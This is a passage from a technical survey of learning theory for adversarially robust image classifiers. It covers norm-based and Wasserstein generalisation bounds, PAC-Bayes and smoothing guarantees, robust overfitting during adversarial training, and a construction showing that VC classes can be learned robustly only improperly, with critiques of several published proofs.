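The theorem in the 2026 paper had circulated as a preprint since 2022, and Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, set out to remove its explicit dependence on width. Their bound has the same form as one that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved for ordinary training in 2017. Let s_j limit the spectral norm of layer j and a_j the sum of its absolute weights, and let B̃ be the largest norm of an attacked input. Apart from logarithmic factors, the gap is at most of order

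B̃ · Π_j s_j · (Σ_j (a_j/s_j)^(2/3))^(3/2) / √n

for a loss that changes no faster than the network's output. Setting B̃ to the largest norm of a clean input recovers the ordinary bound.

The proof uses Maurey's lemma. A weight matrix whose entries have absolute values summing to at most a is a weighted average of matrices that each have a single nonzero entry, a or −a. By sampling k of these and averaging them, we get a sparse approximation with an error of order a/√k times the norm of the input. There are at most (2h²)^k such averages, so the logarithm of the size of the cover grows only logarithmically with the width h.

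The published proof has a gap. It chooses the sparse matrix for a given input, but the intermediate adversarial example may depend on that choice. A concentration inequality for random matrices closes the gap by showing that some sparse average is close to the original matrix in spectral norm, and therefore approximates it on all inputs of bounded norm at once. This adds only another logarithmic factor, which the stated bound already omits.

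The new bound can be larger than the old one because a_j/s_j can grow with the width. This ratio is 512 for an identity matrix of width 512 and about 4,600 for a matrix of that size with independent Gaussian weights. With five such Gaussian layers, the sum in the new bound is about 52,000. The earlier bound, which also holds with spectral norms in place of Frobenius norms, has a corresponding factor of about 1,900 before constants. The new bound is better when most of a layer's weight is on relatively few connections.

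Xiao and colleagues conclude from the 2024 result that robust and ordinary generalisation have nearly identical complexity. For an ℓ∞ attack, this conclusion depends on the length of the attacked inputs, since B̃ can exceed B by ε√d. Yin and colleagues had shown that a term of order ε√(d/n) is unavoidable for networks constrained only by the product of their spectral norms.

### Weight norms and measured gaps

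In the 2026 paper, Xiao and colleagues test whether the quantities in their bound help to explain poor robust generalisation. They trained 88 VGG networks, with 11 to 19 layers, on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. They used PGD with 20 steps for training and 40 for testing, allowing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The table gives their results for VGG-19 on CIFAR10.

| Training | Clean training error | Clean test error | Attacked training error | Attacked test error |
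|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 10.45% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0% | 26.34% | 0.02% | 58.92% |

The ordinary network has no gap under attack, but only because it misclassifies every attacked image in both sets. The adversarially trained network has a gap of 59 percentage points under attack and 26 points on clean images.

Across architectures and datasets, the product of Frobenius norms divided by the margin was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why the clean gap rose from 10 to 26 points. The product and the gap did increase together, which agrees with the earlier results on spectral complexity. But the size of the product predicts the size of the gap poorly. The product was around 10^9 for VGG-11 and 10^12 or more for VGG-19, although the two networks had gaps in a similar range.

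They attribute the further rise from 26 to 59 points to the factors outside the product, which are larger in their adversarial bound than in the ordinary one. This explanation is weaker because both gaps belong to the same network, with the same weights, and the attack can lengthen a CIFAR10 image by at most 1.74, or about 6% if the root-mean-square pixel value is one half. Most of the difference between the two bounds comes from the factor h, which remains in the adversarial bound even when ε = 0 and so reflects the method of proof rather than the attack. The 2024 bound removes h, but it then predicts almost the same gap for clean and attacked images.

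Experiments with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, give more direct evidence that norms matter. Adding weight decay to adversarial training reduced both the product of norms and the robust gap. Stronger weight decay narrowed the gap further on VGG-16 but raised the training error, so some of the narrowing came from fitting the training data less well. At a weight decay of 0.009, the network failed to learn, with 90% error on both training and test images. The smallest product of norms that Xiao and colleagues obtained with adversarial training, 6.0 × 10^12, was still about three times the product for ordinary training. They suggest that networks with small weights may be unable to fit the attacked training images, but they have not tested this at scale.

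### Whether the bounds are numerically informative

For linear classifiers the bound can be well below 1, as the MNIST-sized example shows, but none of these papers reports a value below 1 for a trained deep network. The 2026 bounds exceed 10^9 for VGG networks on CIFAR10, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that norm-based bounds tend to be "excessively large in practical scenarios", with or without an attacker. They leave tighter bounds as an open problem and claim only that their own identify factors that affect robust generalisation. Mustafa and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues in their 2024 paper, compare how fast different bounds grow but do not evaluate them on trained networks.

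Even with a tighter complexity term, the bound would still depend on the true worst-case training error, which may be higher than the 0.02% measured with PGD for VGG-19. A large adversarial complexity limits what uniform convergence can guarantee, but it doesn't prove that robust learning is impossible. For some hypothesis classes, a different learning rule succeeds where robust empirical risk minimisation fails.

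## Attackers who choose a distribution instead of a single perturbation

The last two sections treated an attack as a change to each example. Theorists also treat it as a change to the whole distribution of inputs. Some do this to cover every possible attack with one set of distributions, which also includes distributions that no attacker could produce. Others do it to describe weaker attackers, who draw perturbations at random instead of searching for the worst one.

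### From the worst perturbation to the worst distribution

Tu and colleagues treat the attacked examples as draws from a new distribution and guard against the worst distribution in a ball around D. We write D_f for the distribution of attacked examples (x*, y), where x* is the worst allowed perturbation of x against the model f.

The ball uses Wasserstein distance. A coupling of two distributions D and Q is a plan for moving probability from one to the other. Formally, it is a joint distribution of pairs (z, z′) in which z has distribution D and z′ has distribution Q. If d(z, z′) is the distance between two examples, then

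W_p(D, Q) = inf over couplings of (E d(z, z′)^p)^(1/p)

For p = 1, this is the average distance that probability travels under the cheapest plan.

Pairing each clean example (x, y) with its attacked version (x*, y) gives a coupling of D and D_f. The labels agree and the attacker moves x by at most ε, so every pair is at most ε apart. The average of d^p is therefore at most ε^p, and its pth root is at most ε. W_p(D, D_f) is the infimum of this root over all couplings, so W_p(D, D_f) ≤ ε.

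This argument works for every f, so a single ball of radius ε around D contains all the distributions D_f. If R_ε(f) is the highest risk of f under any distribution in the ball, then R_adv(f) ≤ R_ε(f).

### Estimating the worst case from a sample

Write ℓ_f(z) for the loss of f on the example z = (x, y). For p = 1, a duality theorem by Gao and Kleywegt gives

R_ε(f) = min over λ ≥ 0 of {λε + E φ_{λ,f}(z)}

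φ_{λ,f}(z) = sup over z′ of {ℓ_f(z′) − λ d(z, z′)}

Here λ is the penalty per unit of distance, and φ is the highest value the attacker can reach after subtracting the penalty for the move from the loss. Since φ is a function of the clean example, the swapping argument applies as it did when we moved the attack into the loss. The proof must now bound the gap for every λ as well as every model.

Let J be Dudley's integral for the class of losses. Let C be the largest loss and diam the largest distance between two examples. Tu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the adversarial risk of f is at most

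R_n(f) + min over λ of {λε + ψ_f(λ)} + 24J/√n + 12√π · Λ · diam/√n + C sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where ψ_f(λ) is the sample average of φ_{λ,f}(z_i) − ℓ_f(z_i), and Λ is the width of the range of prices that the proof has to consider.

Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, had already bounded the worst-case risk over such balls. They assumed that every loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, and they considered all values of the dual variable from 0 to L. For p = 1, their extra term is proportional to L · diam and stays the same even when ε = 0. Tu and colleagues allow a different rate of change for each function and example. Their Λ is at most L and at most C/ε, because a larger value of the dual variable could never be optimal.

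When ε = 0, the extra term vanishes and the bound reduces to the usual one. But Λ has to cover the whole class, so if some losses in the class are nearly flat and others are steep, Λ stays wide for any small positive ε, and the improvement for weak attacks may be slight.

A simpler bound holds for losses that change by at most L per unit of distance. A perturbation of length ε raises such a loss by at most Lε, so we can add Lε to the standard theorem's bound without any extra complexity term. The bound by Tu and colleagues is better only if its penalty for the attack is enough below Lε to make up for the term with Λ.

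Tu and colleagues' bound can be very loose even for linear classifiers. With 784 inputs, input norms up to 10, weight norms up to 1 and 60,000 examples, their upper limit on the term 24J/√n is about 165, although the hinge loss they use never exceeds 11. For the same class, twice the ordinary Rademacher complexity is at most 0.082. They attribute the bound's dependence on dimension to their use of covering numbers, and suspect that using Rademacher complexity would avoid it.

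### Distributions that no attacker could produce

Suppose the only possible inputs are A and B, which are a distance of 1 apart, and the model errs only on B. The data distribution puts probability 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. An attacker who can move each input by at most 0.1 cannot turn A into B, so the adversarial risk is 0.10.

The ball with p = 1 and radius 0.1 also contains the distribution with 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, because moving probability 0.1 over a distance of 1 gives an average distance of 0.1. The worst-case risk over the ball is therefore 0.20. The ball limits only the average distance, so a small amount of probability can move far if the rest stays where it is.

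A larger p lets less probability move far. The most that can move from A to B is 0.1^p, which is 0.01 for p = 2 and 0.0001 for p = 4. In the limit p → ∞, Pydi and Jog note in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) that W_∞(D, Q) ≤ ε exactly when some coupling moves every point by at most ε. Khim and Loh prove in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) that the worst-case risk over the W_∞ ball of radius ε equals the adversarial risk. For finite p, the worst-case risk over the corresponding ball is only an upper bound on the adversarial risk.

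However, a larger p makes the worst-case risk harder to estimate. The extra term in Lee and Raginsky's bound is proportional to diam^p/ε^(p−1), so going from p = 1 to p = 2 multiplies it by diam/ε. For inputs of norm up to 10 (a diameter of 20) and ε = 0.1, that is a factor of 200.

The ball can also contain distributions with wrong labels. Tu and colleagues count a changed label as a distance of 1 in their examples, so with radius 0.1 an attacker can flip 10% of the labels without changing the inputs. Assigning a larger distance to label changes would reduce this effect but increase diam.

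The extra distributions can change which model a learner prefers. In an example from Lee and Raginsky, z is uniform between 0 and 1. The first model has a loss of 1 everywhere. The second has a loss of 0 when z is below 1 and 100 when z is 1 or more. If an attacker can move each point by at most 0.001, only points above 0.999 can reach 1, so the second model has an adversarial risk of 0.1, which is lower than the first model's risk of 1. But if the attacker can choose any distribution in the Wasserstein ball with p = 1 and radius 0.001, it can move the top 4.5% of points to 1. This raises the second model's risk to about 4.5, so the first model now has the lower risk.

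With 50 training examples, a learner who minimises the worst-case risk over the ball chooses the first model more than 99% of the time. Lee and Raginsky present this as an advantage, because the second model is dangerous if the population drifts. But against an attacker limited to 0.001 per example, the first model has ten times the risk of the second.

### Balls around the training sample

One can also centre a Wasserstein ball on the training sample and make it large enough to contain D. The worst-case risk over the ball then bounds the true risk from above, without a complexity term. Similarly, *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) bounds the generalisation error of an adversarially trained classifier by the W_1 distance between the sample and D.

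That distance shrinks very slowly in high dimensions. *Concave Certificates* (2026) puts the necessary radius at order n^(−1/d) for n examples in d dimensions. For d = 784 and 60,000 examples, n^(−1/d) is 0.986, and halving it would take 2^784 times as many examples. Real images may have a much lower effective dimension, but even with 20 dimensions, halving the radius would take about a million times as many examples.

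### Averaging over perturbations

In *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) bound two risks that cannot exceed the adversarial risk. They assign each example a distribution ω of allowed perturbations. The averaged adversarial risk is the probability that the model errs after one random draw from ω. The averaged-max risk is the probability that it errs on at least one of N draws, so it rises with N.

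Their models are weighted majority votes over a set of classifiers, with prior weights π and final weights ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the averaged adversarial risk of a classifier drawn from ρ exceeds its value on n training examples by at most

sqrt((KL(ρ‖π) + ln((n + 1)/δ))/(2n))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The majority vote has at most twice the risk of a classifier drawn from ρ. Drawing more perturbations per example does not shrink this term, because all the perturbations of one example depend on the same clean input.

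The bound requires ω to be fixed before anyone sees the examples used to compute the bound. Viallard and colleagues explain that ω may depend on π, which they also fix in advance, but not on the final weights ρ. They therefore compute the perturbations by attacking the prior vote, which they train on a separate set of about 7,000 images. They choose among the priors from 20 training epochs using the same examples that they use to compute the bound, and they account for this choice with a union bound, which adds ln 20 to the numerator.

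The certificate thus covers attacks that transfer from an earlier model. Viallard and colleagues call their setting white-box because the attacker knows both π and ρ, but an attacker who uses ρ to compute perturbations can produce perturbations that do not follow ω.

In the experiments, the voters were decision trees that classified images into two classes. The table gives results for IFGSM, an iterative version of FGSM, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1. To sample from ω, Viallard and colleagues attacked the prior vote once per image and added 100 different noise samples of up to 0.01 per pixel. They computed the bounds on 5,000 images at 95% confidence.

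| MNIST digits and training | Averaged test error | Bound on averaged error | Test error under ordinary IFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7, no defence | 6.6% | 17.0% | 8.4% |
| 1 and 7, trained on noisy IFGSM | 1.3% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| 4 and 9, no defence | 15.7% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| 4 and 9, trained on random noise | 12.8% | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| 4 and 9, trained on noisy IFGSM | 7.6% | 24.8% | 12.6% |

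All these bounds are well below 1, unlike the bounds for deep networks in the previous two sections. But they don't always hold for the ordinary adversarial risk, although Viallard and colleagues conclude that they also give useful guarantees on it. In two of the rows for 4 and 9, the error under ordinary IFGSM was higher than the bound on the averaged error. The bound was above the ordinary error when the training matched the attack, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

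For the undefended vote on 4 and 9, a similar bound for the maximum over 100 draws was 77.6%. This is above the 46.1% error that ordinary IFGSM caused on the vote trained for that bound, but the bound still covers only perturbations drawn from ω.

### Why an average can miss a rare input

In high dimensions, the perturbations that fool a model can be extremely rare among those allowed and still be easy to find. Take the linear classifier from the previous section, whose weights on the 784 pixels are equal and have Euclidean norm 1, and suppose that every image has a margin of 1. If we raise or lower each pixel by 0.1 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the margin moves by about 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it falls by 1 or more is below 2 × 10^(−22).

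An attacker who knows the weights can choose every direction so that the changes add up. This lowers the margin by 2.8 and makes the classifier err on every image, so the adversarial risk is 1, even though the averaged adversarial risk is practically zero. Taking the maximum over several draws hardly changes this, since even with a billion draws per image, the probability of finding an error is below 2 × 10^(−13).

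A PAC-Bayes bound on the average would be numerically tight here. If the classifier is fixed in advance and makes no errors on 5,000 randomly perturbed images, a sharper form of the bound by Viallard and colleagues limits its averaged risk to 0.23% at 95% confidence. More data would bring this limit closer to zero, but we would still learn nothing about the attacker.

Viallard and colleagues show that the adversarial risk exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of attacked and randomly perturbed inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In this example it is almost 1, so the inequality allows any adversarial risk.

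### Choosing one distribution from a family

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, give the attacker a choice between distributions. Each input x has a family U(x) of distributions. The attacker picks one of them, and chance determines the perturbed input z. The distributional adversarial loss of f is

E max over u in U(x) of P_{z∼u}(f(z) ≠ y)

This risk equals the averaged adversarial risk when every family contains a single distribution, and the ordinary adversarial risk for a finite perturbation set when each distribution always produces one fixed input. The families must not depend on f, but the attacker may study f before choosing a distribution from them.

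Suppose each family has at most k distributions and the class has VC dimension v. To estimate the loss of every f to within α, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have clean examples numbering on the order of

(v ln(mk/α) + ln(1/δ))/α²

and, for each example, m draws from each distribution in its family, where m is of order ln(1/α)/α².

The proof compares the training sample with a ghost sample that has its own perturbations. Together they contain about 2nmk perturbed inputs. A class with VC dimension v can label that many points in only about (2nmk)^v ways, so the number of clean examples needed depends on k only through log k. But the computation grows in proportion to k. For k = 100 and α = 0.1, each clean example needs about 23,000 perturbed versions, ignoring constant factors.

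The theorem also extends to infinite families. If every distribution in a family is within total variation distance τ of one of k representatives, the learner can sample from the representatives alone, and the estimation error grows from α to α + τ.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses this idea to protect the deployed classifier. It runs a base classifier on many copies of each input, each with its own Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common prediction. An attacker can shift the centre of the noise but cannot choose the noise, so rare damaging inputs have little influence on the result.

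In Ahmadi and colleagues' terms, the Gaussian centred on the clean input represents every Gaussian centred on an input the attacker can reach, so k = 1. If the noise has standard deviation σ per pixel and the attack has Euclidean length at most r, then τ is 0.20 for r = σ/2 and 0.38 for r = σ, regardless of the number of dimensions.

The resulting guarantee is weak. The smoothed classifier can err only when the base classifier mislabels at least half the noisy copies, so its adversarial risk is at most twice the distributional adversarial loss. With r = σ/2, this bound is at least 0.39 even if the base classifier makes no mistakes on noisy training images. σ must be about eight times r to bring the contribution of τ below 0.1, and that much noise may hide what the image shows.

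The usual certificate for smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019, is tighter than adding τ because it uses the shape of the Gaussian for each example. If the base classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of a clean image, it errs on at most 3.4% of the noisy copies of any image within σ/2 of the clean one. Adding τ to the 1% gives a weaker bound of 21%.

Ahmadi and colleagues also show how to make a randomised classifier deterministic by fixing t samples of its randomness in advance and taking a majority vote of the t resulting classifiers. For a finite perturbation set, t must be of the order of the logarithm of the set's size. With ten possible values for each of 784 pixels and moderate settings for the other quantities, their formula gives a t of about three million.

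An experiment on CIFAR10 used a vote over only 11 networks, each trained with its own fixed random filters. This vote classified 63.0% of images correctly under PGD, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws of the filters. Under AutoAttack, a set of attacks that is normally stronger than PGD, the accuracies were higher, at 67.0% and 65.9%. This suggests that AutoAttack missed many damaging inputs, so the true adversarial accuracy may be lower than either test indicates.

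## How the attack distribution moves during adversarial training

In most of the theory so far, the learner picks a model and the attacker responds once. Adversarial training repeats this exchange thousands of times. At each step, the learner attacks a batch of training examples, usually by running PGD against the current weights, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked batch. The new weights change the attack, so the next attacked batch comes from a different distribution.

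Let w_t be the weights after t updates, A_t(x, y) the attacked version of x against those weights, and D_t the distribution of the attacked examples. With learning rate η, the next weights are

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇_w (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(A_t(x_i, y_i)), y_i), with the gradient taken at w = w_t

Adversarial training computes each gradient with the attacked inputs held fixed, so the update at step t is an ordinary training step on the examples attacked at that step. The next step uses D_{t+1}, the attack distribution for the updated model.

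In the earlier threshold example, this process may never settle. f_0.6 has a lower error than f_0.5 on the points stored against f_0.5, so a learner who retrains on them may switch to f_0.6. An attack on f_0.6 then moves the points between 0.6 and 0.7 below 0.6, but never below 0.5. f_0.5 makes no errors on these new points, so the learner switches back and the cycle starts again. Adversarial training takes a small step each time instead of retraining fully, but its training distribution also keeps moving.

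### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described robust overfitting, in which the robust training loss keeps falling after a certain point in adversarial training while the robust test error rises, often soon after a cut in the learning rate. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Tian, 2025) reproduces one of their CIFAR10 runs, in which the error on attacked training images fell almost to zero but the error on attacked test images ended at 51.4%. After ordinary training, the error on clean test images is about 4%.

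Test error under attack can rise during adversarial training even when the training attack is weak. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, trained a network against three-step PGD, and its test error under the same attack began to rise after the first learning rate cut.

### Training new networks on frozen attacks

Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, investigated whether D_t itself becomes harder to learn. They saved the weights at checkpoints during adversarial training and attacked every training and test image against each saved network. They then trained a new network from random weights on each checkpoint's attacked training images, without further attacks, and tested it on the attacked test images from the same checkpoint. Every new network reached zero training error, so its test error equals its generalisation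 gap.

The table gives the average test errors of the new networks over five runs. The reduced ImageNet has ten classes with 5,000 training images each.

| Dataset | New network | PGD attack | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Wide ResNet-34 | 10 steps, up to 8/255 | 3.6% (epoch 80) | 23.89% (epoch 120) |
| CIFAR100 | Wide ResNet-34 | 10 steps, up to 8/255 | 19% (epoch 80) | 48.99% (epoch 120) |
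| Reduced ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 5 steps, up to 4/255 | 21.65% (epoch 20) | 38.52% (epoch 60) |

On all three datasets, the error rose at about when robust overfitting set in. On MNIST, where a small convolutional network trained against 40-step PGD did not overfit, the error of the new networks stayed low throughout. Tian and Mao also varied the weight decay used in adversarial training on CIFAR10. Stronger weight decay reduced both the robust generalisation gap and the error of the new networks.

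Tian's thesis reports a similar trend on CIFAR10 for an 18-layer ResNet. The new network had a test error of 4.13% on clean images and 6.06% on images attacked against an untrained network. The error rose to 11.38% on images attacked against the epoch 80 checkpoint and 24.89% on those attacked against the epoch 200 checkpoint. Elsewhere the thesis gives 3.6% for epoch 80, so the size of the early increase is uncertain.

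The increase is surprising because every D_t lies within Wasserstein distance ε of the clean distribution. However, a flaw in the experiment could produce the same pattern. Tian and Mao treat the stored training and test images as independent samples from D_t. This is correct for an untrained network, but once training begins, the weights depend on the training images. By the end of adversarial training, the saved network correctly classifies almost all attacked training images but misclassifies roughly half of the attacked test images. The perturbations in the two stored sets may therefore differ systematically.

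Each new network learns from one set and is tested on the other. PGD uses the true label, so the perturbations may contain information about that label. A network that learned to use this information on the training images could misclassify test images whose perturbations follow a different pattern. Its error would then rise along with the robust generalisation gap, even if D_t were no harder to learn.

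### Local dispersion

To explain why D_t might become harder, Tian and Mao assume that each clean image is an unseen anchor image x* plus small random noise ρ, and has the anchor's label. The local dispersion of the attack is the average squared distance between two noisy copies of the same anchor after the attack:

disp_t(x*, y) = E ‖A_t(x* + ρ, y) − A_t(x* + ρ′, y)‖²

The dispersion, meaning the expected squared distance between two independently attacked copies of an image, equals twice the total variance of the attacked image. If the classifier is linear and pixel values have no limit, the attack shifts both copies by the same amount, so the dispersion comes from the noise alone. If the classifier is a network with a curved decision boundary, the attack may push the copies in different directions. For two attacked CIFAR10 images, opposite shifts of 8/255 in 1% of the pixel values add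 about 0.12 to the squared distance.

Suppose one noisy copy is in the training set and another is in the test set. If the dispersion is low, the attacked copies stay close together, and a model that is right about one is likely to be right about the other.

Tian's thesis turns this argument into a bound for every model in a class. Suppose the losses lie between 0 and C and change by at most L per unit of distance. For a fixed D_t and n examples with d pixel values each, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every generalisation gap is at most

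(2L/√n) sqrt(E disp_t) + 2(Lε√d + C)/√n + 2C sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The proof splits the difference between the training sample and a ghost sample into two parts. Different noise around the same anchor gives the dispersion term, and different anchors give the next term.

The bound contains no measure of the size of the class. Tian avoids Rademacher complexity because bounding it requires restrictions on the class. He also argues that it is too pessimistic for deep networks, which can memorise random labels, and that it does not account for how training selects a model.

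The theorem is false for classes that can memorise their training data. Suppose images have 784 independent pixel values between 0 and 1, with no attack and almost no noise. For every possible training set, let the class contain a function whose loss on an image is the distance to the nearest image in that set, capped at 1. With 10,000 training images, this loss is 0 on all of them. Two random images are typically about 11 apart, so the loss is 1 on practically every new image. The gap between training loss and expected loss on new images is therefore almost 1, while the theorem limits it to less than 0.05 at 95% confidence.

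The error is in the step that introduces random signs, where the proof fixes the worst function before averaging over the signs. A correct proof must allow a different function for each set of signs, so the bound again depends on the complexity of the class. For linear scores with weight norm at most L, the corrected argument gives the same dispersion term, so dispersion can still matter when the class is limited.

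The 2023 version of the theorem avoids this error by covering only one function fixed in advance. But for such a function, Hoeffding's inequality gives a smaller bound that doesn't involve dispersion. Neither result covers a network trained on the sample.

### How dispersion changes during training

Dispersion may still be a useful measurement, even though the theorem does not establish its role. *Adversarial Training May Induce Deteriorating Distributions* (Tian and Mao, 2025) attributes the growing difficulty of D_t to rising dispersion. In the thesis, Tian estimated dispersion from 250 pairs of noisy copies per image, using Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. On CIFAR10, all three estimates rose similarly during adversarial training. Dispersion also rose on CIFAR100 and the reduced ImageNet, but it fell on MNIST, where there was no robust overfitting.

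With the smallest noise level, the CIFAR10 estimates stayed between roughly 0.12 and 0.22. The dispersion term contains a square root, so even an increase across this whole range would raise it by only about 35%. In the thesis's learning curves, the error of the new networks more than doubled between epochs 80 and 200. Dispersion therefore follows the trend in the error, but it changes too little to explain the size of the increase.

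In the 2023 experiments, attacked images also moved closer to the clean ones as training went on, while the directions of the perturbations spread out. Tian and Mao suggest that the decision boundary becomes more irregular as the network memorises attacked training images. If so, this dispersion may be as much a result of overfitting as a cause of it.

### Bounds that follow the weights

Tian and Mao's work on algorithmic stability directly accounts for the training path. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the weights it produces. In adversarial training, a small change in the weights also changes the attack, which affects the next update.

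They measure this effect by the expansiveness q of the attack, which is the largest change in the attacked input per unit of change in the weights, ignoring weight changes below a small threshold. After T updates, the main term of their bound on the average gap is proportional to

(1/n) Σ_{t=0}^{T} (2 + aq)^t

where a depends on the smoothness of the loss. The sum is at least 2^(T+1) − 1, so it exceeds 50,000 after only 15 updates. A 200-epoch run on CIFAR10 with batches of 128 takes about 78,000 updates, which makes the bound useless as a numerical guarantee.

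According to the analysis, instability may arise because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a tiny change in the weights can reverse the direction in which it moves a pixel. The expansiveness then grows without limit as the threshold shrinks, and the bound need not approach zero as n grows.

Tian and Mao tested this by replacing the sign function with a smooth approximation. Smoother versions led to smaller generalisation gaps, as predicted. They were also weaker attacks, and networks trained against them could remain vulnerable to ordinary PGD even on the training images. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from making the task easier.

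### A PAC-Bayes bound along the training path

In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang (2026) explain robust overfitting through the curvature of the training loss and the randomness of the updates. Training uses random batches, so the weights after t updates have a probability distribution ρ_t. Xu and Zhang approximate ρ_t by a Gaussian, calculate how its mean and covariance change over short periods, and apply a PAC-Bayes bound at each stage.

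Their explanation centres on the curvature-weighted variance, ½ Σ λ_i v_i. Here λ_i is the curvature of the adversarial training loss in direction i, and v_i is the variance of the weights in that direction. Let g_i be the variance of the gradient noise and κ the momentum, which controls how much of the previous update the next one retains. In a steady state,

λ_i v_i = η g_i / ((1 − κ)(2 − ηλ_i/(1 + κ)))

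The steady state requires every λ_i to be below 2(1 + κ)/η. With Xu and Zhang's momentum of κ = 0.9, this limit is 38 for a learning rate of η = 0.1 and 380 for η = 0.01. A lower learning rate therefore lets training enter regions of higher curvature. Xu and Zhang argue that a network needs high curvature in some directions to reach a low adversarial training loss.

In one experiment, an 18-layer ResNet was trained on CIFAR10 against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, with the learning rate cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The first cut immediately reduced the estimated curvature-weighted variance, and the robust test error fell. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest curvatures rose fourfold and the gradient noise doubled. The estimated curvature-weighted variance and the robust test error also gradually increased. In ordinary training, by contrast, curvature and gradient noise fell almost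 to zero after the second cut.

Xu and Zhang conclude that the growing variance term drives robust overfitting. But this term comes from expanding the average *training* loss under ρ_t. It measures how much random variation in the weights raises that loss, so it cannot by itself explain a growing gap between training and test loss. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the divergence from the prior limits that gap. The part of the divergence that Xu and Zhang highlight rose after each cut in the learning rate, then stayed roughly constant while overfitting continued.

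Curvature also matters less in the steady-state formula than in their explanation. If λ_i is far below its limit, λ_i v_i depends mainly on the learning rate and the gradient noise. If curvature started at any value allowed before the first learning-rate cut and then increased fourfold, λ_i v_i would rise by at most a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 2 from the noise.

Experiments with adversarial weight perturbation give some independent support for the role of curvature. This method trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. It limited the growth of curvature and gradient noise, and reduced the robust generalisation gap. It also resulted in a higher training loss, so part of the reduction in the gap may come from fitting the training data less closely.

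### Separating a harder distribution from a worse solution

If D_t becomes harder to learn, new networks should do worse on D_t from later checkpoints, even when trained on images that were not used in the original adversarial training. Xu and Zhang's explanation instead predicts that overfitting depends on the learning rate and the curvature of the solution, even if the difficulty of D_t stays the same.

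The existing experiments cannot separate these explanations. On CIFAR10, the new networks' error jumped between epochs 80 and 120, an interval that includes a cut in the learning rate. The experiments that vary weight decay have the same problem, because weight decay changes the solution and the attacks at the same time.

A cleaner test would divide the training images into two halves. The researchers would adversarially train a network on the first half, use its saved weights to attack the second half and the test images, and train new networks on the second half only. The saved weights would then be independent of the images in both attacked sets, so both would be samples from D_t. If the new networks' error still rose at later checkpoints, the distribution would have become harder for that training method. If the rise disappeared, the original result probably came from the difference between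 attacks on images the network had trained on and attacks on images it hadn't.

The researchers could also train several networks on the same stored images from one late checkpoint, varying the learning-rate schedule or penalising curvature. Because the distribution would be identical, any consistent difference in test error would come from the solutions the networks reached. Repeating the original adversarial training at a constant learning rate would show whether dispersion and the new networks' error still rise if the rate is never cut.

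## Robust learning of classes with finite VC dimension

Robust empirical risk minimisation chooses the function in a class with the lowest worst-case loss on the training sample. It is the idealised form of adversarial training, and the uniform bounds in earlier sections justify it whenever the complexity of the worst-case losses shrinks as the sample grows. For some very simple classes, this complexity never shrinks, and the method fails however much data it has. A vote among many robust minimisers works for these classes, and two papers from 2026 prove that it needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning.

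### What the learner has to achieve

The results use the framework of PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In the robust version, the learner knows the perturbation set U(x) of every input x and receives m independent clean examples. It outputs a classifier f. The attacker studies f and then, for each new example (x, y), may replace x with any z in U(x). The adversarial risk is

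R_adv(f) = P(f(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x))

A class H is robustly learnable if, for every ε and δ, some finite number of examples guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the adversarial risk of the learned function f is at most ε above the lowest in H. The same number must suffice for every data distribution. In the realisable case, some function in H has zero adversarial risk. The agnostic case does not require this.

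A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper learner may output any function, such as a majority vote among members of H. In ordinary learning the distinction matters little, because the VC dimension d of H determines whether learning is possible. If d is finite, any rule that picks a member of H with the fewest training errors succeeds, and if d is infinite, every learner fails, proper or improper.

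### A class on which every proper learner fails

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly.

The construction uses 3m inputs, all labelled +1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap, where m is the number of training examples. Each classifier in the class outputs +1 everywhere except at m special points, one in each of m inputs' perturbation sets. It is therefore vulnerable at those m inputs and robust at the other 2m. The class contains one classifier for every choice of m vulnerable inputs, and no two classifiers share a special point.

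This class cannot label two points in all four ways. If some classifier outputs −1 on both points, both are special points of that classifier. Every other classifier then outputs +1 on both, so no classifier outputs −1 on just one of them.

Now let the data distribution be uniform over 2m of the inputs, chosen at random and unknown to the learner. The classifier that is vulnerable only at the m excluded inputs has an adversarial risk of zero. But the m training examples reveal at most half of the 2m inputs. A proper learner has to output a classifier with m vulnerable inputs, and the best it can do is choose one whose vulnerable inputs are all missing from the sample. At least half of the missing inputs are among the 2m, so on average at least m/2 of the vulnerable inputs are too, which makes the average adversarial risk at least 1/4.

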